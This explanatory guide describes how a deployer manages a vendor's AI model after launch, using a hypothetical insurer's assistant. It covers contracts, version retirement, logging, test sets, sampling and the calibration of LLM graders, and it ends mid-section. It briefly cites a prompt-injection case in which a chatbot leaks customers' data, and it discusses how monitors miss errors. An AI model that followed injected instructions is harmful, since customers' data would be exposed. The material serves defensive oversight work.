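# Managing the risks of a vendor's AI model after deployment

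## What an organisation can and cannot change in a vendor's model

Managing the risks of a vendor's AI model after deployment means finding, limiting and reporting the failures of a model that one company (the vendor) trained and another organisation (the deployer) uses. Usually only the vendor can retrain the model. When a bank or a town council runs a chatbot on a vendor's model and the chatbot gives false or dangerous answers, the deployer has to respond mostly with measures outside the model.

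A hypothetical insurer has a customer assistant on its website that runs on a vendor's language model, accessed over the internet. The assistant answers questions about policies, looks up the customer's own contract and can open a claim. It handles 100,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 2,000, such as telling a customer with a burst pipe that the policy covers the damage when it does not. That is 50 serious errors a month, or fewer than two a day.

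### Weights and the layers around them

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, the model contains no line of code about burst pipes that an engineer could look up and correct.

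Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing power but a lot of human labour. It includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. After a failure, "retraining" can mean any of this work that changes the model's weights.

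The insurer's customers use an AI system, which is the model plus everything around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content checks to a model such as GPT-5. The insurer's system includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the insurer places before every conversation), a store of policy documents from which software fetches passages, and a tool that opens claims. It also includes filters (separate programs or models that check what goes in or comes out) and staff who take over difficult cases. Changing any of these can alter what the customer reads without changing the model's weights.

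Several companies may own the pieces. In the usual chain a model maker trains the model, an application vendor builds a product on it, and a deployer buys the product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and whose hosting comes from another, while a third firm adds guardrails and company knowledge. Each generally sees and controls only the components it manages. The insurer's chain is shorter, because it built the application itself. (The EU AI Act has its own legal roles, and the "provider" of a finished system under the Act need not be the firm that trained the model.)

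### Three ways to get a model

What a deployer can change depends on how it obtains the model. Microsoft tells its customers that their duties depend on whether they use finished software, a platform or infrastructure they run themselves. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides responsibilities in a similar way, layer by layer.

The insurer uses a hosted interface (API), through which its software sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. The weights never leave the vendor, so the insurer cannot retrain the model itself. Some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the vendor's machines do the training, but a deployer should not count on it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, then on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned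 model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers cannot start new jobs either. Their existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, so the vendor decides how long a repair made this way lasts. Modifying a model, for example by fine-tuning it, can also weaken the safety features its maker put in, sometimes unintentionally, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns.

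With a finished product, such as an office assistant or a ready-made service desk agent, the deployer has less control over the model. It can adjust settings and business rules, and may be able to choose between models if the seller offers a choice. CoSAI lists the customer's responsibility for the model layer itself as "N/A". The application vendor may be no more able to retrain the model than the deployer, since it often rents the model from another company. A request for a repair then has to pass through two companies.

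A deployer that downloads a model's weights holds its own copy, which the vendor cannot alter or withdraw remotely. Retraining that copy is technically possible, but the organisation may lack the means to do it. Almost no one can repeat the pre-training, and the original training data is often not public. Fine-tuning costs much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. But a deployer that wants to remove one fault still needs good examples of the right behaviour, staff who can run the training, tests to show that the change has not broken something else, and a licence that allows the change. A deployer that lacks any of these is in roughly the same position as the insurer, except that if the maker publishes a corrected version, the deployer must notice it, test it and install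 it without help.

Control then divides roughly as follows. The table adapts CoSAI's division, splitting its broad layers into the parts that a deployer acts on separately.

| Layer | Hosted interface | Finished product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the model at all, and for which tasks | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Human review | Deployer | Deployer, within the product's workflow | Deployer |
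| System prompt | Deployer | Application vendor; deployer adjusts settings | Deployer |
| Data sources | Deployer | Deployer picks from the connections on offer | Deployer |
| Tool permissions | Deployer | Application vendor builds the tools; deployer switches them on or off where it can | Deployer |
| Filters | Vendor's own, plus any the deployer adds | Mostly application vendor | Deployer |
| Choice of model and version | Deployer, among versions the vendor still serves | Application vendor, unless it offers a choice | Deployer |
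| Computers that run the model | Vendor | Vendor or its supplier | Deployer |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor, if it sells the service | Vendor | Deployer, given data, skill and licence |
| Original training and its data | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |

The system prompt is less powerful than it looks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates defaults, which a customer's instructions can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. The insurer can change the assistant's tone or the length of its answers, but no wording should lift a hard rule. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the behaviour it intends, partly because training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. An instruction therefore makes the right answer more likely but does not guarantee it, and over 100,000 conversations a month some answers will be wrong.

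### Who answers for a failure

CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, a chatbot exposes customers' personal data after a prompt injection attack, which slips instructions into the text a model processes. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating one customer's processes from another's, and the application developer for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having a procedure for incidents.

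This works well where each layer has an obvious barrier that either held or failed. The burst pipe case is harder to divide by layer. Suppose the insurer's document store held last year's policy wording, the system prompt asked for short answers, and the model tended to leave out qualifications in short answers. Perhaps none of these would have misled the customer alone. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, where nobody can lift out the ingredient that tastes off and sometimes the fault is in the combination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little practical guidance on where to draw boundaries in systems that combine several vendors' parts, and lists the question as unsolved. A list of accountable parties is still useful because it settles who must start work on what, although it will not always identify the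 cause.

Customers may not care which layer of the system failed. CoSAI cites a case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer information about bereavement fares that contradicted the airline's policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay $812.02.

### What each side can see

Tracing a cause is difficult partly because the evidence is split between companies. The vendor knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. It also handles requests from many customers, so it can see a pattern in a fault that appears only once at each of a hundred firms. But it seldom learns what happened after the model answered. The insurer's vendor may process a polite, fluent answer about water damage and never hear that the insurer refused the claim three weeks later.

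The insurer has the claim file, the complaint and the correct policy wording, but it knows only what the vendor chose to publish about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the same arrangement in hiring. The model's maker passes documentation to a company that builds the application, which then gives the software and its instructions to a human resources department. The department sees the output and deals with the applicants, but relies on disclosures from the two companies for everything else.

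More disclosure would help, but suppliers can't disclose risks they don't know about. In its account of AI supply chains, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not have noticed the risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts interact, so that it can stay hidden until somebody uses the whole system. Williams and colleagues add that a model's maker is unlikely to foresee every modification its customers will make, and that customers may lack the access or information to judge the risks of their own changes.

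*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a sensible rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under this rule, the insurer decides whether an answer about cover was wrong and how much harm it did, and the vendor works out what in the model made the answer likely. Some questions need evidence from both companies, and the rule does not cover how they should combine it.

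### Corrections after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out an early framework for acting on a model already in use. It was written for developers of the most capable models and focuses on catastrophic harms, such as a model giving out a process for developing airborne rabies. It covers only models whose developer keeps control of access, because a developer cannot enforce restrictions on weights that others have downloaded. Its evidence consists of invented scenarios and practices borrowed from cybersecurity and other industries, so the framework is an untested plan. Its tools apply well enough to smaller harms, but the thresholds for using them would have to change.

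The toolkit has five kinds of correction, and a deployer can apply a version of each within its own service:

- **Restrictions on users.** The insurer can block an abusive account, or limit the assistant to its own staff for a week.
- **Limits on frequency.** It can cap the number of conversations, which also caps the number of errors. At 20,000 conversations a month and the same error rate, the 50 serious errors become 10.
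- **Limits on capability.** It can filter outputs, reset long sessions or require approval before the assistant acts. Removing a capability from the model by further training stays with the vendor.
- **Limits on use.** The assistant can go on giving out opening hours and stop answering questions about cover.
- **Shutdown.** The insurer can switch off its own assistant. It cannot take the model off the market, and other insurers will go on using it.

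O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. A deployer can do all of the preparation that concerns its own service. It can monitor its own conversations, but it cannot inspect a hosted model's internal calculations. The limits are clearest in the execution stage, which consists of containment (stopping the harm from spreading) and remediation (fixing the root cause). A deployer can nearly always contain a failure. It can remediate one that began in its own documents or instructions, but if the root cause lies in the weights, it has to wait for the vendor or change models.

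In one of the framework's scenarios, the developer imposes a correction by cutting the number of prompts per hour for all customers except safety-critical ones it has approved in advance. An insurer's website would probably not be exempt. The framework advises developers to agree fallbacks with their customers, such as an earlier model, human operators or software without AI, and to include a contract clause that protects the developer when it imposes a correction. The deployer has to arrange its own protection before the assistant goes live.

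For the insurer, the work runs in this order:

1. Before launch, agree with the vendor on notice, support and access to information, choose a version of the model, and decide which records to keep.
2. Once the assistant is live, find the 50 bad conversations among the 100,000.
3. Watch for changes that the vendor makes to the model, announced or not.
4. When a failure turns up, judge how serious it is and whether to stop the assistant, return to an earlier version or replace the model.
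5. Correct what it can from outside, with filters, instructions, data, permissions and human review.
6. Report the failure to the vendor, to the authorities where the law requires it, and to the customers who relied on a wrong answer.

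## Contracts, versions and records to settle before launch

In March, a customer complains that an insurer's AI assistant told them in January that their policy covered a burst pipe. To find out what happened, the insurer needs the conversation transcript, the policy wording that its software fetched and the exact version of the model that answered. It may also need someone at the vendor who will answer questions. If the insurer kept no log, or the vendor withdrew that version in February, nobody can reproduce the answer or work out how many other customers received it.

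### Terms to agree with the vendor

A large deployer may be able to negotiate its contract, but a small one usually has to accept standard terms. The small deployer should still check those terms for the points below, because it will have to make its own arrangements for any that are missing.

A vendor can change a safety filter, a default setting or a hosted search tool while the model keeps its name, so the contract should require notice of more than new model versions. It should say which changes count, how many days ahead the vendor will announce them and to whom. Otherwise, the insurer could spend a week looking for a fault in its own documents when the vendor's change caused the problem.

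The contract should require the vendor to give notice of its own security breaches and of serious faults that other customers have reported. Without this term, an insurer may learn from a refused claim that the model drops exclusions from its contract summaries, weeks after the vendor found out.

The vendor should name a safety contact, either a person or a staffed desk, that can bring in engineers, because a general support queue is a poor place to report that an assistant is giving dangerous advice. The insurer should also name its own safety contact.

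To investigate a disputed request, the insurer needs the vendor to preserve its records of the request before they are routinely deleted, answer technical questions within a set number of days, and rerun the prompt on the model version that handled it. A regulator may ask the insurer questions that only the vendor can answer. The contract should also set a date before which the vendor will not retire the version, and a period in which the old and new versions both run.

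Hospitals have published guidance on some of this. The Joint Commission, one of the largest accreditors of US hospitals, issued it in September 2025 with an industry coalition. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask vendors:

- how they tested and validated the tool for its intended use;
- whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients;
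- what risks, biases and limitations they know of, and for which populations they checked for bias.

The two sides should also discuss during procurement who will monitor the tool. They should set up a channel for the vendor to tell the hospital about model changes that might call for an unplanned performance check, and for the hospital to report problems it finds. The guidance recommends defining permitted uses of data, exporting only the minimum necessary, forbidding re-identification of patients, and reserving a right to audit the vendor, with penalties.

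These good questions leave gaps. The audit right applies to the data agreement, so it would not by itself let a hospital examine how a model changed. The guidance also sets no minimum notice for model changes and does not ask for a guaranteed retirement date. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reported that the guidance gives few specifics on implementation, which the two organisations planned to supply later in playbooks.

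### How long a version lasts

Version pinning means asking the vendor for one named, dated version of a model rather than whichever is newest. The alternative is an alias, a name the vendor can point at a different model. Google pointed its alias "gemini-flash-latest" at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. A deployer that uses an alias agrees in advance to model changes it has not tested.

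A pinned version works only while the vendor still serves it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set out minimum notice periods. Google announces retirements on its Gemini API in a changelog, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the most recent entries. Google Cloud, Google's platform for business customers, has separate lifecycle rules, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record changes to lifecycle dates.

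| Interface | Notice before retirement | A recent case | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, to 14 January 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, to 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| Google's Gemini interface | Varies by model in the changelog | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, to 1 December 2026 | Go to a newer model in this case |
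| Google Cloud (rules as of May 2026) | Date announced once the next stable version is out; new access closes a month before | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: date moved from October 2026 to March 2027 | Typically fail |

A vendor's published minimum notice period is weaker than a contract term. OpenAI already had its six-month rule in August 2026, but in October it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice that the models would be retired. The rule allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, and OpenAI lists no reason for these retirements. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that they came "without required notice".

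Google's practice is harder on a deployer that has pinned a version. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it deprecated the model and began redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in the changelog. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, is due to be deprecated and have its requests redirected on 15 December, after two weeks' notice. Google also wrote in September that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice, but it gave notice for 2.5 Pro 45 days later.

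A redirected request may be worse for the insurer than a failed one, although it looks better to most businesses because the website keeps working. Staff notice within minutes when a failed request takes the assistant offline, but after a redirection the assistant keeps giving fluent answers from a model the insurer has never tested, in more than 3,000 conversations a day. An insurer on this interface should treat the redirection date as a shutdown date and either move or switch the assistant off before then.

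Retirement dates also depend on the product bought. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later but leave the developer interface unchanged. According to OpenAI's help pages, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, but only in custom versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's models have separate retirement schedules on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud. Anthropic warns cloud customers to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email. In the forum question *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer had found an October 2026 retirement date on one Google platform and no shutdown date on the other. The contract should therefore name the platform as well as the model.

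Vendors also retire the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its testing service, Evals, for shutdown on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. Anthropic removed "temperature", a setting that controls how random answers are, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. The insurer should keep its master copies of prompts and tests on its own systems. It should also plan to change models roughly once a year. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, before 9 November 2027, which is a long commitment for this market.

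### Safeguards on the interface the deployer buys

A vendor may run the same model in its own chat application and on the interface it sells to developers, with different protections for each. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes the company's measures to prevent political bias, detect misuse and direct people to accurate voting information. A town council that builds an election assistant on Anthropic's developer interface should not assume that the interface includes all of these measures.

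The insurer should ask the vendor for a written list of the safeguards on its interface, showing which are on by default and which the insurer must switch on. It should then test them through the same account, platform and settings that its customers' questions will use. The vendor's public chat application is a different system, so trying questions there does not test the one customers will use.

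### What to record for each conversation

An investigator has to reconstruct the circumstances in which the assistant answered, and can use each of the following records to settle a different question about the burst pipe.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the answer came before or after a change of model |
| System prompt version | Whether an instruction, such as "keep answers short", cut out the exclusion |
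| Retrieved documents | Whether the model saw this year's policy wording or last year's |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the assistant looked up the right customer's contract |
| Filter decisions | Whether a filter missed the answer, or flagged it and let it through |
| Customer's messages and final output | What the customer asked and actually read |

The log also needs to include the time and the vendor's identifier for the request, so that the vendor can find the same event in its own records. A version number is enough for prompts and policy documents if the insurer archives every version. When a deployer uses a finished product, the application vendor may hold most of these records, in which case the contract needs to give the deployer the right to export them.

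Privacy law limits the records an organisation can keep, because a conversation about a flooded house can contain an address, bank details and a remark about someone's health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and often for its deletion, although an organisation may keep what it needs for a legal claim. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will require deployers of "high-risk" systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, but an assistant that only answers questions about home insurance probably falls outside that category.

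A workable compromise is to keep full conversations for a fixed period, perhaps a year for an insurer whose disputes take a long time to surface, then delete the text and keep only the technical fields. If a complaint arrives, the insurer keeps the related records from being deleted or changed. It should limit who can read the logs and tell customers that it keeps them.

The vendor's copy of the requests is a poor backup for the insurer's own log. Vendors commonly delete requests after a set period, and some offer a setting under which they store nothing. Many insurers will want that setting because it protects customers' privacy, but it leaves the vendor with no record to examine after a failure. The insurer's log is then the only evidence.

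### Building a fixed test set

A fixed test set is a stored set of prompts with expected results that the deployer runs again whenever something may have changed. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the current and new models and compare the outputs before switching. A fixed test set makes this much easier because the requests already exist.

Before launch the insurer has no conversations with its assistant to draw on, but it has years of telephone transcripts, emails, complaints and claims decisions that it later reversed. It can build the set in five steps:

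1. Collect real questions, both the common ones and those where a wrong answer would cost a customer most.
2. Replace names, addresses and contract numbers with invented ones.
3. Save the policy wording and customer record that the assistant should consult with each question, so that a later change in the documents does not look like a change in the model.
4. Have two experienced claims handlers write down, separately, the facts that a correct answer must contain and the statements it must not make. If they disagree, the policy wording may itself be unclear.
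5. Set part of the collection aside, so that the people who write the system prompt never see it and cannot tune the assistant to it.

Pairs of similar cases are especially useful. The same policy may cover a pipe that bursts overnight but not one that has leaked for six months, and a model that has started to miss exclusions will tend to give both the same answer. The set also needs questions that the assistant should refuse or pass to a person.

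The insurer does better to test with a few hundred deliberately difficult cases than with questions picked at random. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a serious error, a random set of 300 has only a 14% chance of including at least one, since 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14. To have a 95% chance, the insurer would need about 6,000 questions, and an expert would have to check every answer. However, the score on difficult cases does not directly measure the live error rate, because a model that fails 5% of hard questions could fail only 0.05% of ordinary ones.

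After launch, the insurer adds each confirmed failure to the test set as a new case. It should number each version of the set and keep the old ones, or it won't know whether a score fell because the model got worse or the test got harder.

### Who can stop the assistant

Barrett and colleagues build on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends that organisations assign responsibility for deactivating an AI system whose performance departs from its intended use. The Joint Commission guidance also advises designating a person to lead the use of AI tools. Whoever is responsible for deactivation also needs a way to turn the system off without the vendor's help, permission to do so without first consulting the sales department, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

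Suppose a change on a Friday evening raises the assistant's serious errors from 50 a month to 500, or about 17 a day. If only a committee that meets on Monday morning can stop the assistant, roughly 40 more customers will receive a seriously wrong answer over the weekend. If there is a fallback, such as a staffed telephone line, an unnecessary stop leads to longer telephone queues and some annoyance.

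The insurer should let the duty manager stop the assistant on reasonable suspicion and require a more senior person to approve the restart. It should also rehearse the stop before launch, because staff sometimes discover only in an emergency that the off switch closes the chat window but leaves the claims tool running.

### Who bears the loss

The Canadian case mentioned earlier, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows that a deployer can be liable for its chatbot's answers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found negligent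 misrepresentation, holding the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court, but its reasoning closely fits the burst pipe case. The insurer should expect to be held liable to its customer, and can recover money from the vendor only as far as their contract and the law allow. Vendors' standard terms often disclaim the accuracy of outputs and cap the vendor's liability, so the insurer should read those clauses before it estimates what its 50 serious errors a month may cost.

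In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product, including software accessed over the internet. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply a safety update that it could have supplied. A vendor that can still update its model may therefore remain liable long after release.

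The directive would not help the customer with the burst pipe, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A claim would be possible if the assistant told a customer that it was safe to switch the electricity back on in a flooded kitchen and the customer was hurt. Even then, the parties could argue about whether the fault lay in the software or only in information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals.

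The directive can also make the deployer liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A deployer that fine-tunes downloaded weights could fall under this rule. An insurer that builds its own assistant on a hosted model may also count as the manufacturer of the finished system, with the vendor as the manufacturer of a component. A contract can divide the cost of liability between the two companies, but it cannot remove the injured person's rights.

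The directive also makes good records more important. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An insurer that deletes its logs after a year should at least keep records of any conversation it knows led to an injury.

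## Finding failures in live use

Once the assistant is live, the insurer logs 100,000 conversations a month and doesn't know which 50 contain a serious error. The wrong answers read as fluently as the right ones. Some errors come to light through a complaint or a disputed claim, but staff have to search for the rest.

### Complaints, overrides and refused claims

Customers complain only if they find out that an answer was wrong. If the assistant wrongly says that the policy covers a burst pipe, the customer finds out when the claim fails. If it wrongly says that the policy does not cover the pipe, the customer may pay a plumber, never claim and never learn of the mistake.

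Asking every customer for a rating is of limited help in finding failures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quote a practitioner who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Staff often don't respond either. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, mentions a language model with 322 registered users and a user survey that drew 91 complete responses. Customers who do respond may well rate a wrong answer highly if it sounds confident.

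When staff can overrule an AI tool, their overrides are another source of evidence about its failures. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) advises radiology departments to examine a sample of the cases in which a radiologist overrode the tool, because expert review of every case is unrealistic. It is an opinion article with no trial behind it, but the advice is easy to follow. Overrides miss the cases in which the radiologist makes the same mistake as the tool or accepts its answer unchecked, and sometimes the radiologist is wrong to override. The insurer will have few overrides to study, because its assistant answers customers directly and staff see only the conversations it hands over.

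Operational measures, such as response times and failed requests, are the easiest to collect. They show whether the assistant is running, but a fast answer can still be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand with an automated quality gate. In one set of 381 test conversations, the gate marked 121 as failures, all because the agent had returned no response. Some operational measures can still suggest that answers are bad. For example, if more customers ask for a person after a question about water damage, somebody should read those conversations.

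The best evidence of whether the assistant answered a question about cover correctly is the insurer's later decision on the claim. Whenever the insurer refuses a claim, it can search its logs for earlier conversations with that customer and compare the assistant's answer with the decision. This finds errors that nobody complained about, but it finds them late. If a fault begins in January and surfaces in March, the assistant may have misled about 100 customers by then. The method also misses customers who never claimed because of a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty across many uses of AI, where the correct answer needed to check an output often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or never becomes available.

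### What a random sample can show

Reading a random sample of conversations avoids these blind spots because every conversation is equally likely to be picked, whether or not anyone complained. It works well for common faults. If 1% of answers leave out the excess that the customer must pay, a reviewer who reads 300 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Serious errors are much rarer. If 1 in 2,000 conversations contains one, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The insurer could do this review properly every month and find no serious errors in most months.

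Even when a sample contains no errors, the insurer can use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so after *n* reviews with no errors, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 reviews, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 serious errors a month, which is six times the real number. The same result sounds much better if the insurer reports only that it read 1,000 conversations and found no serious errors.

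As with the test questions before launch, the insurer needs to review about 6,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one serious error. At five minutes each, that is 500 hours of reading, or roughly a month's work for three full-time reviewers. If the reviewers overlook one error in five, the insurer needs 7,500 conversations. Reviewing this many conversations still gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 6,000 reviews turn up three errors, the expected number, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to almost 150 errors a month.

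### Sampling where errors are likely

The insurer can find far more errors with the same effort by reading more of the conversations likely to contain them. Suppose that 200 of the month's conversations led to a complaint and another 9,800 were about whether the policy covers a loss. The table shows an invented but plausible distribution of the 50 errors and one way to spend 1,000 reviews.

| Group | Conversations | Serious errors | Reviewed | Errors found, on average | Conversations each review represents |
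|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a complaint | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Other questions about cover | 9,800 | 35 | 500 | 1.8 | 19.6 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 5 | 300 | 0.02 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 11.8 | |

The reviewers find about 12 serious errors in 1,000 reviews, whereas a random sample of the same size each month would contain one every two months. But the 1.2% error rate can't be applied to the whole month's traffic, because the sample contains too many complaints to be representative. Doing so would give an estimate of 1,200 serious errors instead of 50.

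To correct the bias, the insurer weights each error by the number of conversations its review represents. On average this gives 10 × 1 + 1.8 × 19.6 + 0.02 × 300, which comes to 50 when the figures aren't rounded. The correction works only if the insurer sets the sampling rates in advance and records them. If reviewers open whatever looks interesting, nobody can calculate the weights afterwards.

The corrected estimate can still change sharply from month to month. Most months the reviewers will find no errors in the "everything else" group, but a single error there would add 300 to the total. The insurer should not drop that group to save time, because it chose the groups based on where it expected trouble, and a new fault may appear somewhere else, for instance in answers about how to cancel a policy.

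### Grading by a second model

A second language model can read every conversation and score it against written criteria, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers usually evaluate the judge by how often it agrees with human reviewers and by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement).

On clear yes-or-no questions, graders perform nearly as well as people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, asked whether a given response broke a given rule. The grader agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labelled 522 summaries of support cases. A grader based on GPT-4o matched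 the auditor's labels better than ordinary human annotators did on almost all measures, and worked about 15 times faster.

Graders are less reliable when they have to make finer distinctions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disagrees with them. One question had four possible answers about what the model did with its original claim. On responses where both humans gave the same answer, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time, although by kappa it seemed to do about as well as a person (0.52 between the grader and a human, 0.54 between two humans). The match rate rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the question to whether the model kept or dropped its claim. Agreement also varies with what is being graded. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which kappa between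 experts and graders ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation.

Some disagreements arise because the grader lacks information the human has. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that a grader's labels of customer sentiment at Alibaba matched human labels in 87.39% of 500 cases. In one mismatch, a customer wrote "Hello" and asked why a promotion would not work. The grader scored the message as neutral, while the annotators, who knew the business, recognised mild frustration. In another, the grader did not have the full conversation and mistook a factual question for a complaint. The insurer's grader will need the policy wording and the customer's contract, as well as the conversation, to check whether an answer about burst pipes is correct.

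A grader can also have high agreement with reviewers without finding any errors. If the insurer's grader passed every conversation, it would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.95% of the time and catch none of the 50 errors. Its kappa would be zero, so kappa is worth asking for. The insurer needs to know the grader's sensitivity, the share of serious errors it catches.

Zhang and colleagues compared the automated gate for their ordering agent with a thorough human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed every conversation, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These are small numbers from one company's product, and a program generated the test conversations, so the exact rates mean little elsewhere.

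The misses had two causes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The company had also never connected the scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An insurer could easily repeat both mistakes. Its form needs a heading for wrong statements about cover, and a bad score has to reach a person who will read the conversation.

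The grader did better on faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on those that required comparing several messages. This is worrying for the insurer because a customer may mention early on that a pipe has been leaking for months, and the assistant may answer five messages later as if it had burst overnight.

### Calibrating the grader

To learn how far it can trust a grader, the insurer compares it with human experts on a labelled sample:

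1. Collect conversations with and without errors, including every confirmed failure so far. A purely random sample would contain almost no serious errors.
2. Have experienced claims handlers label each one without seeing the grader's score, and settle their disagreements.
3. Run the grader on the same conversations, with the same documents it will have in live use.
4. Calculate its sensitivity and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
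5. Use both numbers to correct the share of live conversations that the grader flags.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the correction, which dates from 1978. The grader's flags are a mixture of errors it caught and harmless conversations it flagged by mistake. Solving for the true error rate gives:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

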